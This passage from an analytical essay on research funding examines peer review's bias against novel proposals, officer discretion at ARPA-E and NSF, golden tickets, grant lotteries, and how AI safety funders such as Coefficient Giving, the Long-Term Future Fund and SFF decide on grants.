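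How long researchers count citations also affects the result, because novel papers take longer to become highly cited. A conventional paper might get 10 citations a year for five years and 2 a year after that, while a novel one might get 2 a year for five years and then 15. The conventional paper would lead by 50 to 10 after five years, but the novel one would lead by 85 to 60 after ten. A funder that evaluates its grants after five years would conclude the novel project had been a poor choice.

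### Novel proposals in education research

A proposal's novelty may be a better guide to the project than the novelty of a later paper. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, studied 8,715 education projects that the US National Science Foundation funded between 1990 and 2020. They used a language model to measure how much each proposal's title and abstract differed from those of earlier projects in the same division. They then compared scientists' publications after their first award with the publications of scientists who would win their first award later.

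Novelty made little difference. The researchers tested three outcomes (the number of papers, citations per paper and the standing of the journals) in four divisions. Only one of the 12 results was significant at the 5% level. In the division for research on learning, more novel proposals were followed by fewer citations per paper. If the tests were independent and novelty had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46%.

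However, when Gao and colleagues compared the most novel 30% of projects with the least novel 30%, the novel ones generally did better on all three outcomes in three divisions, including research on learning. They suggest that only very novel projects may benefit. That may be right, but a result that changes direction with the method is weak evidence for either side. The study also excluded scientists with two or more of the foundation's grants, who probably include many of the most successful, and it counted all of a scientist's publications, including those unrelated to the grant.

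Its results for breadth don't support the British findings. In the division for research on learning, proposals that covered more topics were followed by papers that had fewer citations on average and appeared in less-cited journals. In the division for undergraduate education, they were followed by slightly more papers. The advantage of interdisciplinary work among British engineers may not extend to other fields.

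### How well review scores predict results

Reviewers' low scores for novel proposals would deserve some trust if reviewers could predict which projects will succeed. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The analysis adjusted for applicants' publications, experience and institutions, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

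Other studies find almost no relationship. Wang cites a 2015 study by Lauer and colleagues of 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. They tested whether scores distinguished grants that led to a paper in the most-cited tenth from grants that didn't, and found an "area under the curve" of 0.52. This means that if someone picked one grant of each kind at random, the more successful grant would have the better score 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

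Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the larger dataset, keeping 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%. They concluded that scores predicted productivity poorly, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in it.

The two analyses of the larger set conflict less than they appear to. The average grant in the original analysis had 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, so a difference of 44 corresponds to less than 1% of the variance. An agency with thousands of grants would still gain a good deal by following the scores, even though a single proposal's score is a very weak predictor of how that project will turn out.

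Scores predict results best at the very top. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the reanalysis found that scores predicted results only within the best 2% and had essentially no predictive value between 2% and 20%, a range that includes the usual funding lines of 10% to 20%. The original analysis also found that results changed most steeply with score among the best-scored applications. Even there, scores may predict results partly because reviewers and later readers both favour well-known scientists.

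Near the funding line, a small penalty for novelty can determine whether a proposal is funded. If scores in that range barely predict later results, a panel loses little by funding a novel proposal ranked slightly below a conventional one.

Results from other funders are mixed. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects that one programme had funded out of 2,063 applications. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that peer review of grants is at best a weak predictor of performance and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work. "Bias" may be too strong a word, since a weak link between scores and results doesn't show that novel proposals in particular deserved higher scores.

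### What funded projects can't show

All these studies compare scores with results only for projects that won funding, which makes reviewers look worse at prediction than they are. Suppose scores and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. If the funder pays for the best-scoring 15%, the correlation among funded projects falls to about 0.25, because their scores vary much less than scores across all applications.

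Wang gives two further reasons, citing *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015). When agencies fund a proposal with a poor score, they make an exception because someone saw a merit that the score missed, so these projects should do better than others with the same score. Funders also often renegotiate a project after review. If the scientist fixes the flaw that lost her points and the project succeeds, the reviewers look mistaken, although their criticism may be why it succeeded.

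Nobody knows how much funders should correct for reviewers' bias against novelty, because that depends on how the rejected projects would have done if funded. Reviewers may be quite good at recognising hopeless proposals but poor at ranking strong ones. In that case, a funder should trust its panel to reject the worst applications but not to choose among those near the funding cutoff.

When the 2009 economic stimulus law gave NIH extra money, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 R01 grants that fell just below its usual cutoff, along with 458 that met it. According to Wang, a 2015 study by Danthi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in citation impact per million dollars between the two groups.

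This is some of the best evidence that funders lose little by funding lower-scored proposals. But the grants below the funding cutoff were smaller and shorter, so equal impact per dollar doesn't mean equal impact per project, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal. Testing whether the institute had held novel proposals to a higher standard would require comparing novel and conventional grants close to the cutoff.

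In the analysis of 130,000 grants, about 1% had scores in the worse half of all applications, but NIH staff funded them anyway. Within this group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Staff seem to have been good at spotting proposals that panels had underrated. But they made very few such choices, presumably only when they felt sure, so their success doesn't show how they would do if they chose every grant.

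### What citations leave out

Almost all of this evidence treats citations as a measure of value. Gao and colleagues list some effects of education research that citations don't measure, including changes in teaching, what students learn, and whether governments use the findings. Similarly, a medical paper can be cited thousands of times without improving anyone's health.

Useful failures also earn few citations. A careful experiment that shows a popular idea to be wrong may save other laboratories years of work, but few of them will cite it, because they drop the idea and publish nothing on it. Citations also don't show what would have happened without the grant. If three other teams were about to make the same discovery, the grant brought it forward by only a few months, yet the paper may still collect hundreds of citations. Both problems probably make citations understate the value of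 novel work, because it fails more often and fewer other teams are working on the same question.

The most serious problem with the outcome test is that reviewers and citing authors often belong to the same field. If a whole field wrongly dismisses a theory, its reviewers will give low scores to proposals based on that theory, and its scientists will ignore the papers from any that get funded. The scores then predict the citations very well, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that citations to novel papers come from a wider range of disciplines, so outsiders sometimes see value in work that specialists overlook. But an idea that only specialists could use would have no such readers, and its lack of citations would make the panel's low score look correct.

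## Programmes that let one person decide

Some funders allow one person to approve a project that other reviewers dislike. This person is usually a programme officer, a scientist or engineer the funder employs to run its grants in some area. A few funders give the power to individual panel members instead. Other funding doesn't require anyone to approve a particular project, so the scientist decides alone what to work on.

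### Programme directors at ARPA-E

The best evidence about programme officers comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US Department of Energy agency that began funding risky energy technology in 2009. It is modelled on the military research agency DARPA, whose managers may ask for outside opinions but don't have to follow them.

ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for renewable three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. According to the National Academies, the law gives directors this discretion by design, in place of strict scoring by reviewers.

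*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the choices of ARPA-E's directors with those that review scores alone would have produced. This was possible because ARPA-E collects scores but lets its directors ignore them. The study covers 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which directors selected 31%. Each proposal had three reviews on average and an overall score from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

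The directors often overruled the reviewers. In the battery programme, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so Goldstein and Kearney counted any chosen proposal that ranked tenth or lower as "promoted" over a better-scored rival. Directors had promoted 55% of the 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total. The share would have been about 69% if they had ignored the scores, so they evidently gave the reviewers' opinions a little weight.

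When two proposals to the same programme had the same average score, directors tended to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more. A proposal with one standard deviation more disagreement was about 6 percentage points more likely to be selected. Directors seem to have been attracted to proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score no longer made a clear difference. The preference for a high top score is the firmer result. It grew stronger when the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, while the general preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant.

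Directors also seem to have cared little about credentials. Reviewers' scores for technical merit and impact predicted selection, while their scores for the applicants' qualifications and management plans predicted it weakly or not at all. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, by contrast, inexperience was one of the most damaging weaknesses a reviewer could notice. A newcomer with a good idea may therefore benefit more from this kind of director than an established scientist would.

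Goldstein and Kearney had no count of new keywords or references, so they can't say whether directors preferred novel proposals. Instead, they searched the reviewers' comments for 15 adjectives. Only "creative" clearly predicted selection after they accounted for the average score. If one of three reviewers used it, the proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher, though I would not put much weight on this result. "Novel" appeared in 21% of reviews and made no detectable difference.

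Only about 2% of reviews contained the word, and 15 independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 1% level by luck. Reviewers also gave higher scores to proposals they described as "risky", perhaps because ARPA-E asks for high-risk ideas. Its directors may have had less reviewer caution to correct than they would have had at NIH.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had produced a publication, a patent application, or a commercial result such as private investment, a new company or a product. Three-quarters of the projects had at least one of these by the end of 2015 or soon after. Compared with similar projects that had high average scores, promoted ones were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have a publication, 2.6 points more likely to have a patent application and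 3.1 points more likely to have a commercial result. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the estimates are rough, and the one for publications is compatible with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage. Projects promoted despite an especially harsh review were 14 points less likely to have a patent application, though one such result in 15 comparisons could easily be chance.

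Performance may have been equal because directors are good at finding strong projects among those with low scores, or because the scores say so little about a project's prospects that almost any selection from the same pool would have done as well. Goldstein and Kearney would have needed results from the well-scored proposals that directors rejected to tell which explanation is right, and nobody has those results. The directors also supervise the projects they choose, which may have improved the results. The oldest projects had been running for only six years. The paper discloses that Kearney works for a venture firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding. Still, the results count against the worry that officers with this much freedom will waste the money on favourites.

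### Small grants without outside review

The US National Science Foundation gave its programme officers a more limited freedom. *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* (Seiken) reports that the foundation created Small Grants for Exploratory Research in 1989 after complaints about reviewer conservatism. For most of the scheme's life, an officer could award up to $200,000 for up to two years based on a proposal a few pages long, with no outside review. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes an evaluation that the foundation later commissioned. Between 1990 and 2006 officers made 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million in total, and most were far smaller than the rules allowed.

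Before applying, a scientist usually described the idea to an officer, who said whether it was worth writing up. In 2005, 76% of applications succeeded, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals, largely because officers had already discouraged the ideas they didn't want.

One grant in the early 1990s went to a researcher who wanted to detect DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. No refereed paper had suggested sequencing DNA this way, and a reviewer would have needed to know both chemistry and physics to judge the proposal. The officer thought that success could make sequencing cheaper by several orders of magnitude. The experiment worked, other laboratories took up the method, and ordinary reviewed grants paid for later research. Another grant went to a biologist who suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affected their behaviour. He had not written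 a full proposal because funders didn't consider the honeybee suitable for genomics.

Wagner and Alexander link more than 10% of the grants to transformative results. They had expected about 1% to be spectacular, and they cite a National Academies estimate that 3% of research projects might be transformative. However, they identified successes from what grantees and officers said about the projects, then checked citations and other documents. A grant could also count if it only opened up an area that later became important. The evaluation shows that officers can recognise some excellent ideas, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they recognise more of them than a panel would.

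It also suggests that fear of reviewers was not the main reason for applying. In a survey with an 80% response rate, 25% of grantees said it was extremely important that a panel would have found their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too contrary to convention. The rest may have liked the speed and the short form.

Two-thirds of the grantees who responded had used their results in a regular proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won a grant, 18% had been turned down and 9% were still waiting. At the time, the foundation funded fewer than a quarter of reviewed proposals. These grantees may have been unusually able, but the small grants probably also gave them the early findings that reviewers look for. A funder could let one officer support an unusual idea until a panel will take it seriously, and leave the larger decision to the panel.

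The foundation let officers spend up to 5% of its budget this way, but an internal review in 2001 found that they were spending only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander think officers were avoiding risk, perhaps because the foundation didn't reward them for taking it. They also regard the high success rate as a sign of caution, since risky projects ought to fail more often. That second argument is hard to test, because critics would have questioned the officers' judgement if few of the grants had succeeded.

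Lack of time could explain the low spending equally well. The officers made about 300 of these grants a year. To spend the full 5% on grants of the same size, they would have had to make about 2,600 a year, most of them after a conversation. A busy officer can spend the same money much faster on a few large proposals that a panel has already ranked.

The foundation replaced the scheme in 2007 with one programme for exploratory work and another for urgent research. *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* (Bobronnikov, 2017) describes a separate initiative, INSPIRE, in which staff again reviewed proposals without an outside panel, but applicants first had to win the support of several of the foundation's directorates. Removing the panel doesn't help an unusual proposal much if several officials must still agree to it. In the voting example above, each additional approval required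 hurt the novel proposal most.

### When scientists choose their own projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, supports biomedical researchers for long periods and lets them decide what to work on. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its investigators' publications with those of scientists who had NIH grants. According to Franzoni and Veugelers's summary, the institute's investigators did more novel work and had more hits and more flops.

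Panels of scientists choose the institute's investigators, so this is not a case of one grantmaker deciding alone. The institute differs from NIH mainly in its terms. Its grants last longer, and it doesn't require preliminary results or expect early ones. It also picks exceptional people, who might have done bolder work whoever funded them. Azoulay and his co-authors acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of the terms. Wang nevertheless calls the study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the rate of exceptional work, which overstates it. But if the terms do matter, who makes the decision may matter less. A panel could offer long grants and tolerate failure, while a lone grantmaker with adventurous taste would probably still get cautious research if he wanted results within a year.

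Block funding goes further, because a university passes the money to its researchers without a competition between projects. In the 2018 study of Japan by Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh, the link described earlier between block funding and creative work depended on researchers' status. Competitive grants were associated with lower novelty among junior and female researchers, but not among researchers of higher status. Similarly, at the European Research Council, novelty hurt early-career applicants most.

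A researcher with access to both grants and internal funds may apply for the grant with her safest project and keep the unusual one for the internal funds. The internal projects would then be more novel even if the source of the money had no effect on what she wanted to study. Somebody at the university also has to divide the block grant, and a junior researcher may depend on that person as much as she would on a review panel.

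### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets each member of a review panel overrule the rest of the panel once. The longest-running example is the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unconventional ideas in science and technology. Since 2017 the Villum Foundation (2025) has given each member of its panel one "decisive vote" per round. Grants run for up to two years and are worth up to 2 million Danish kroner.

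Three reviewers score each application independently, without knowing who wrote it. The panel has 21 members, so in a round with 350 applications each member reads about 50 and can champion one with a "golden ticket". At most 6% of the applications can therefore receive a ticket. According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), the foundation "strives to grant" these applications, but its board can still refuse one if it has strong arguments.

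No published study shows whether the decisive vote leads to better or more novel research. Wang cites a 2026 paper by Bloch, Utoft, Stage and Wooding that used interviews and surveys to examine how the programme's grantees perceived risk. The grantees' accounts can show whether scientists felt free to try something unusual, but not what a panel without tickets would have funded. Villum also introduced the ticket together with anonymous applications and independent scoring, according to Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. This makes the vote's effect hard to isolate, since anonymity alone might help a young applicant with a strange idea.

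Feliciani and colleagues, whose study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation found a penalty after panel meetings, also ran computer simulations of golden tickets. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the tickets, and in some cases partial lotteries, helped to avoid the penalty in these simulations. This result is plausible if the penalty comes from the need to agree. But any simulation rests on assumptions about how reviewers will use their tickets. If most reviewers dislike novel work, they will use them on conventional proposals that narrowly missed funding.

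The US National Science Foundation may provide better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and the foundation's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on October 1, proposes trials. In September 2026 the foundation announced an Office of Metascience, which will study how science works. Wang notes that the proposal for trials includes no evaluation of outcomes.

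Reviewers would have plenty of rejected proposals to rescue. Wang examined the individual votes on 239 proposals rejected in a Swiss National Science Foundation call and found that at least one reviewer had voted above the funding line for 53 of them (22%).

### A test on rejected papers

A researcher can test whether a lone supporter knows something the average score does not reflect only with each reviewer's score for rejected work and some record of how that work turned out. Funders rarely release either, so Wang used reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. In that test, described earlier, the average score was a better guide for filling extra places than one reviewer's enthusiasm.

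Three to five reviewers score each paper. Wang compared several rules using citations over the next two years. He left out 2020, when the scoring scale was different. He expressed citations as percentiles, so a paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than about 60% of the papers submitted that year. The table compares each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
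|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Widest spread of scores | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone supporter: largest gap between the top two scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The gap between the first rule and the last is the 7.75 points reported earlier. It rose to as much as about 12 points when Wang used other years or counted citations over three years. He also concluded that the lone-supporter rule was practically equivalent to a lottery, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than 5 points either way. That holds when the extra places equal 10% of the accepted papers but not when they equal 5%, because the estimate is then less precise. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which somewhat weakens the claim of equivalence.

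Comparing the first and last rules is a little unfair to golden tickets. The lone-supporter rule is designed to ignore how good the reviewers thought a paper was overall, whereas a real reviewer would probably use her ticket on the paper she liked best. The second rule is closer to that, and it did nearly as well as the average score.

A single enthusiastic review provides some information about a paper, but the average score already includes that information, which is a problem for golden tickets. When Wang adjusted the highest score for the average, it no longer did better than the lottery.

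Wang also checked this by pairing papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same average score. Suppose the conference accepts papers that average about 6.5. A paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 has the same average as one with 6, 5 and 5, but only the first has a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs for which he could trace both papers, those with such a reviewer ranked just 0.17 percentile points higher, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8. This is better evidence than the comparison of rankings because it holds the average exactly equal.

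In an earlier study of the same conference, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that papers with more inconsistent reviews received more citations, even among rejected papers. Wang's results only partly agree. Choosing papers with the widest spread of scores beat the lone-supporter rule by 3 points, but it wasn't clearly better than a lottery and was 4.7 points worse than using the average. For grants, Barnett and colleagues (2018) found that disagreement among reviewers had no relation to later citations. But they could follow only the 227 funded projects out of 2,063 applications, and proposals with one supporter and several critics would mostly have been among the unfunded ones.

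Wang's test has other limits as a guide to grants besides its use of finished papers. Authors may have improved their papers after rejection, in which case the citations went to better versions than the reviewers read. The public scores may include changes made during discussion, so some of the enthusiasm Wang measured could be what remained after colleagues objected. The short citation window also favours conventional work.

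Wang couldn't trace citations for 30% of the rejected papers. The pattern held under three different assumptions about them, including that they all belonged at the very bottom, but he admits he can't rule out that they are exactly the papers lone supporters were right about. His main comparisons are also of averages, and a golden ticket rule could produce more of the rare, very large successes its supporters hope for without raising the average.

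Most importantly, no reviewer in the test had a ticket to use. A reviewer who could rescue only one proposal might draw on knowledge that she never put into a score. ARPA-E's directors do something similar. Several told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments, and some gave less weight to reviewers who were far from their own field or known to be harsh. The directors' preference for proposals with a champion could therefore be sensible even if the champion's score adds no information beyond the average score.

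Wang also didn't measure novelty, so his results can't show whether golden tickets would help unusual work. They do give funders a good baseline. A foundation with money for 20 more grants could fund the next 20 proposals by average score, and golden tickets should have to do better than that. Villum has records of real tickets since 2017 and could make the comparison, although it would also have to account for the effect of the grant itself on the projects funded through tickets.

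### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw decides among some or all of the rest. Supporters argue that the ranking near the funding line is mostly noise. Wang cites an Australian study by Graves and colleagues (2011), who recalculated the results of a competition as if different reviewers had judged each application. Of the 620 funded projects, 59% would have lost their grants in some of the recalculations. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications won funding every time.

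Funders use draws in different ways. At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, reviewers filter out weaker proposals, a panel awards half the money to those it considers strongest, and a draw decides the rest, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. New Zealand's Health Research Council holds a ballot in one of its schemes after reviewers screen the applications, and its applicants favour the ballot by about two to one. The Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy also use draws. Mesa's *Q&A* describes a three-year trial at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which hopes the draw will reduce implicit bias and lead to more innovative research.

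A draw doesn't favour conventional proposals over novel ones, but the panel still decides which proposals enter it. Suppose a funder receives 50 conventional and 50 novel proposals, all equally good, and can fund 20. Its panel judges 30 of the conventional proposals and 20 of the novel ones good enough. If the panel then chooses 14 conventional and 6 novel winners, the success rates are 28% for conventional proposals and 12% for novel ones. If a draw picks the winners, the expected rates are 24% and 16%. With the Volkswagen Foundation's method, in which the panel picks the first 10 winners (7 conventional and 3 novel) and a draw picks the other 10, the expected rates are 25.5% and 14.5%.

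The draw halves the gap in this example, and the remaining half comes from the screening. The gap would shrink more if the panel penalised novel proposals mostly in its final discussion, as the Novo Nordisk results suggest. It would barely change if the funder used a draw only to break occasional ties.

In its 2025 round, Villum tried holding the lottery before review. It asked for short expressions of interest, received 1,207, and drew 350 applicants to submit full applications. The aim was to save work. Without the draw, each of the 21 reviewers would have had to read about 172 applications instead of 50. *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* supports this approach, arguing from simulations that funders could spend the time they save on better reviewing, for instance by training reviewers to avoid bias. The draw gave novel and conventional ideas the same chance, but it eliminated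 71% of ideas regardless of quality, and the novel ones that remained still had to get past the reviewers.

None of these schemes has yet produced published evidence that a lottery increases the share of novel projects. In January 2026 Franzoni and Veugelers still described the effects as under test. Unlike the other selection methods in this section, a draw separates winners from losers by chance alone, so a funder that followed both groups could learn what its grants achieved and whether they made more difference to novel projects than to conventional ones. But if a fifth of the proposals in a draw of 200 were novel, there would be only 40 novel proposals to follow, so several funders would probably have to combine their results.

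## How AI safety funders choose what to fund

Most AI safety funders are private and can choose grants however they like, so a researcher who answers a public call for proposals may never face a review panel. At one of the largest funders, staff decide among themselves even when they run a public call. Other funders let several people each direct part of the money without requiring them to agree. This matters to a researcher whose assumptions most of the field rejects, because she might convince one person but is unlikely to convince a majority.

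### Topic lists as a first filter

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave and testing whether AI systems could work together to get around human oversight. Staff starred eight areas as favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that proposals there had to meet a high standard. They expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it. Every project had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

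Many unorthodox agendas would fall under one of the three areas marked with a dagger: language models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual research on AI risk (including work on what an agent is), and "moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, explains the high bar for these areas. Staff thought the first two had long attracted more interest than their tractability justified, and that moonshots had made no clear progress. They also warned that in all three they might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals", and advised anyone with a choice to apply in another area.

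Open Philanthropy wanted new agendas. The same guide says that current research may not be enough to make superintelligent AI safe, and that valuable ideas may not have reached the foundation. The high bar could still be reasonable. Suppose 10 of 100 moonshot proposals are good, and reviewers who know the area would approve 6 of the good ones and 9 of the weak ones. Then 40% of the grants would go to good projects. Reviewers who can't judge the area might approve the same 6 good proposals and 45 weak ones, so only 12% would. Raising the bar would waste less money, but reviewers who can't tell the proposals apart would also reject most of the good ones, so finding a reviewer who knows the area would help more.

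In the endocrine competition, reviewers were more generous to proposals far from their own expertise, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff demanded more from areas they knew less well. The staff acknowledged that the whole list favoured areas familiar to the grant evaluators, and said that it wasn't a ranking of what mattered most.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving* gives some idea of how staff put such lists together. The page describes the work that trainees in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, can do with Coefficient's technical safety team. One task is to write a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, which usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. This seems a sensible way to find good topics, but it will tend to miss agendas with few papers and few experts who take them seriously.

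An unorthodox applicant who accepted the high bar also had to meet the criteria for her area. For a moonshot, these included a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback and a good argument that the central problems were tractable. She also had to explain how her work would address threats such as scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. An applicant who thought the field worried too much about scheming would have had to argue within a framework she didn't accept.

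Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff used to decide whether to ask for more. That is enough space to propose a new test for a familiar danger, but very little for an applicant who must first explain why she thinks the field has misunderstood the danger. However, the guide said moonshot applicants might get a "planning grant" for three or six months to develop the proposal, consult advisers and find partners. These grants resemble the National Science Foundation's small exploratory grants, many of which led to larger ones.

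Other calls are broader. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists a call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also uses a public call. Broad wording admits more research agendas, but researchers proposing a general theory of agents still have to show how it relates to today's most advanced models.

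Coefficient has since moved further away from calls for applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, Coefficient closed one call so that staff could spend more time starting projects themselves. Staff identify a gap in the field, recruit someone to fill it, and help that person set up the project. Coefficient made the change partly because it hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps staff considered critical.

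EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, argues for the other approach. It launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to support early projects, and it expects many of its best grants to go to ideas it wouldn't have known to ask for. This policy is probably better for unorthodox researchers, because a funder that starts from its own list of gaps will look for them only if it already agrees with them about what is missing.

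### Who approves a grant at Coefficient Giving

A proposal that fits the call goes to an investigator, a staff member who examines it and decides whether to recommend it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes up the case for the grant and sends it to a manager and senior leadership, who discuss it with the investigator and decide. Coefficient Giving described much the same procedure when it was called Open Philanthropy. After approval, an outside partner carries out legal checks and makes the payment. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff approve are paid.

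Under this procedure, an applicant needs one investigator to argue for her and senior staff to accept the argument, rather than a high average score. Her chances depend heavily on how much senior staff defer to the investigator. In the earlier voting example, each reviewer approved a good novel proposal with probability 0.3. If the investigator and one senior colleague judged the proposal independently at that rate, both would approve it only 9% of the time. If the colleague instead accepted nine out of ten of the investigator's recommendations, the proposal would be approved 27% of the time, close to the 30% it would have if the investigator decided alone.

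Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes* contrasts two approaches. In one, programme officers find projects and decision-makers judge them. In the other, decision-makers choose people they trust and defer heavily to them. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner favoured having as few decision-makers as possible, because a grant that many people have to understand tends to need evidence that is easy to check. She hoped senior staff would eventually do little more than check a claim or two.

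A note added in March 2017 turned this into a rule known as 50/40/10. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, after some basic checks. Coefficient still gives certain senior staff a small pool of money for such "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval process.

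Under that rule, an officer with a $30 million budget could have spent up to $15 million on projects that hadn't convinced her superiors. The 40% would have helped more with a proposal that was unfamiliar or hard to explain than with one whose premises senior staff had already considered and rejected, because they could not easily imagine changing their minds about those premises. The rejected proposal would have had to compete for the $3 million of discretionary money. An officer would also have had to want to fund it, and officers at the National Science Foundation used only about an eighth of the similar freedom they had.

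Toner also wrote that when an applicant was strong enough, staff didn't want to worry much about whether the idea looked strong to them. This helps a respected researcher with a strange idea but does little for an unknown researcher with one. The European Research Council's panels seem to have made a similar distinction when they excused novelty in young applicants from top institutions.

### When the average score decides

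The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017, mostly for work on AI risk in its later years, and announced its closure in 2026. Its managers tried to be "very willing to fund weird things", as the fund told donors in 2023, but they chose grants by a rule that favours proposals nobody objects to.

In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted independently and discussed applications until they reached a consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By 2023, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund had raised this threshold from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 because it had more good applications and less money.

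With a threshold of 2.9, a proposal with one enthusiastic scorer passed only if the other scorers mildly agreed. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and pass, while 5, 2 and 1 average 2.7 and fail. Two perfect scores of 5 and a −2 also average 2.7 and fail. The published rule did not require a minimum number of scorers, so an investigator's score could in principle decide a case if nobody else scored it.

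The threshold was 2.1 points below the highest possible score and 7.9 points above the lowest, so an opponent could lower the average much more than a supporter could raise it. One manager who gave −5 would outweigh three who gave 5, since the four scores average 2.5. The grant would need a fourth 5 to pass.

This asymmetry makes sense if managers reserve −5 for projects that could do harm, but it is harder to defend if they also give very low scores to ideas they consider merely confused. The maximum score of 5 is also a problem for unusual projects, because a manager who thought a project might be worth a hundred ordinary grants could not score it any higher. Managers mostly used the scores to judge whether a grant cleared the threshold, without trying to estimate its expected value.

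People outside the fund had no vote, however enthusiastic they were about a project. The managers described a common kind of borderline applicant, a recent graduate whose mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, was excited about the project when the managers and some of their advisers were not. The managers thought the typical application like this would have fallen slightly below a threshold of 2.5.

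The fund has ended, but its voting rule is still in use. Some of its managers plan to continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale and use of averages, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund without announcing a voting rule.

Final approval caused a different problem. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explains that some of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, grants to companies and grants for work close to policy. Over time, he began to adjust what he was willing to consider. These grants were often unusual because of their legal form, but researchers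 with unorthodox agendas may be more likely than others to work outside an institution and apply as individuals.

Parikh also argues that full-time grantmakers rarely know any area well enough to back promising ideas that others look down on. His fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. The experiments with grant reviewers give this argument mixed support, since expertise made scientists harsher in one experiment and more willing to back divisive projects in another.

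### When one recommender is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gathers temporary grantmakers, called recommenders, for each round. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is willing to support.

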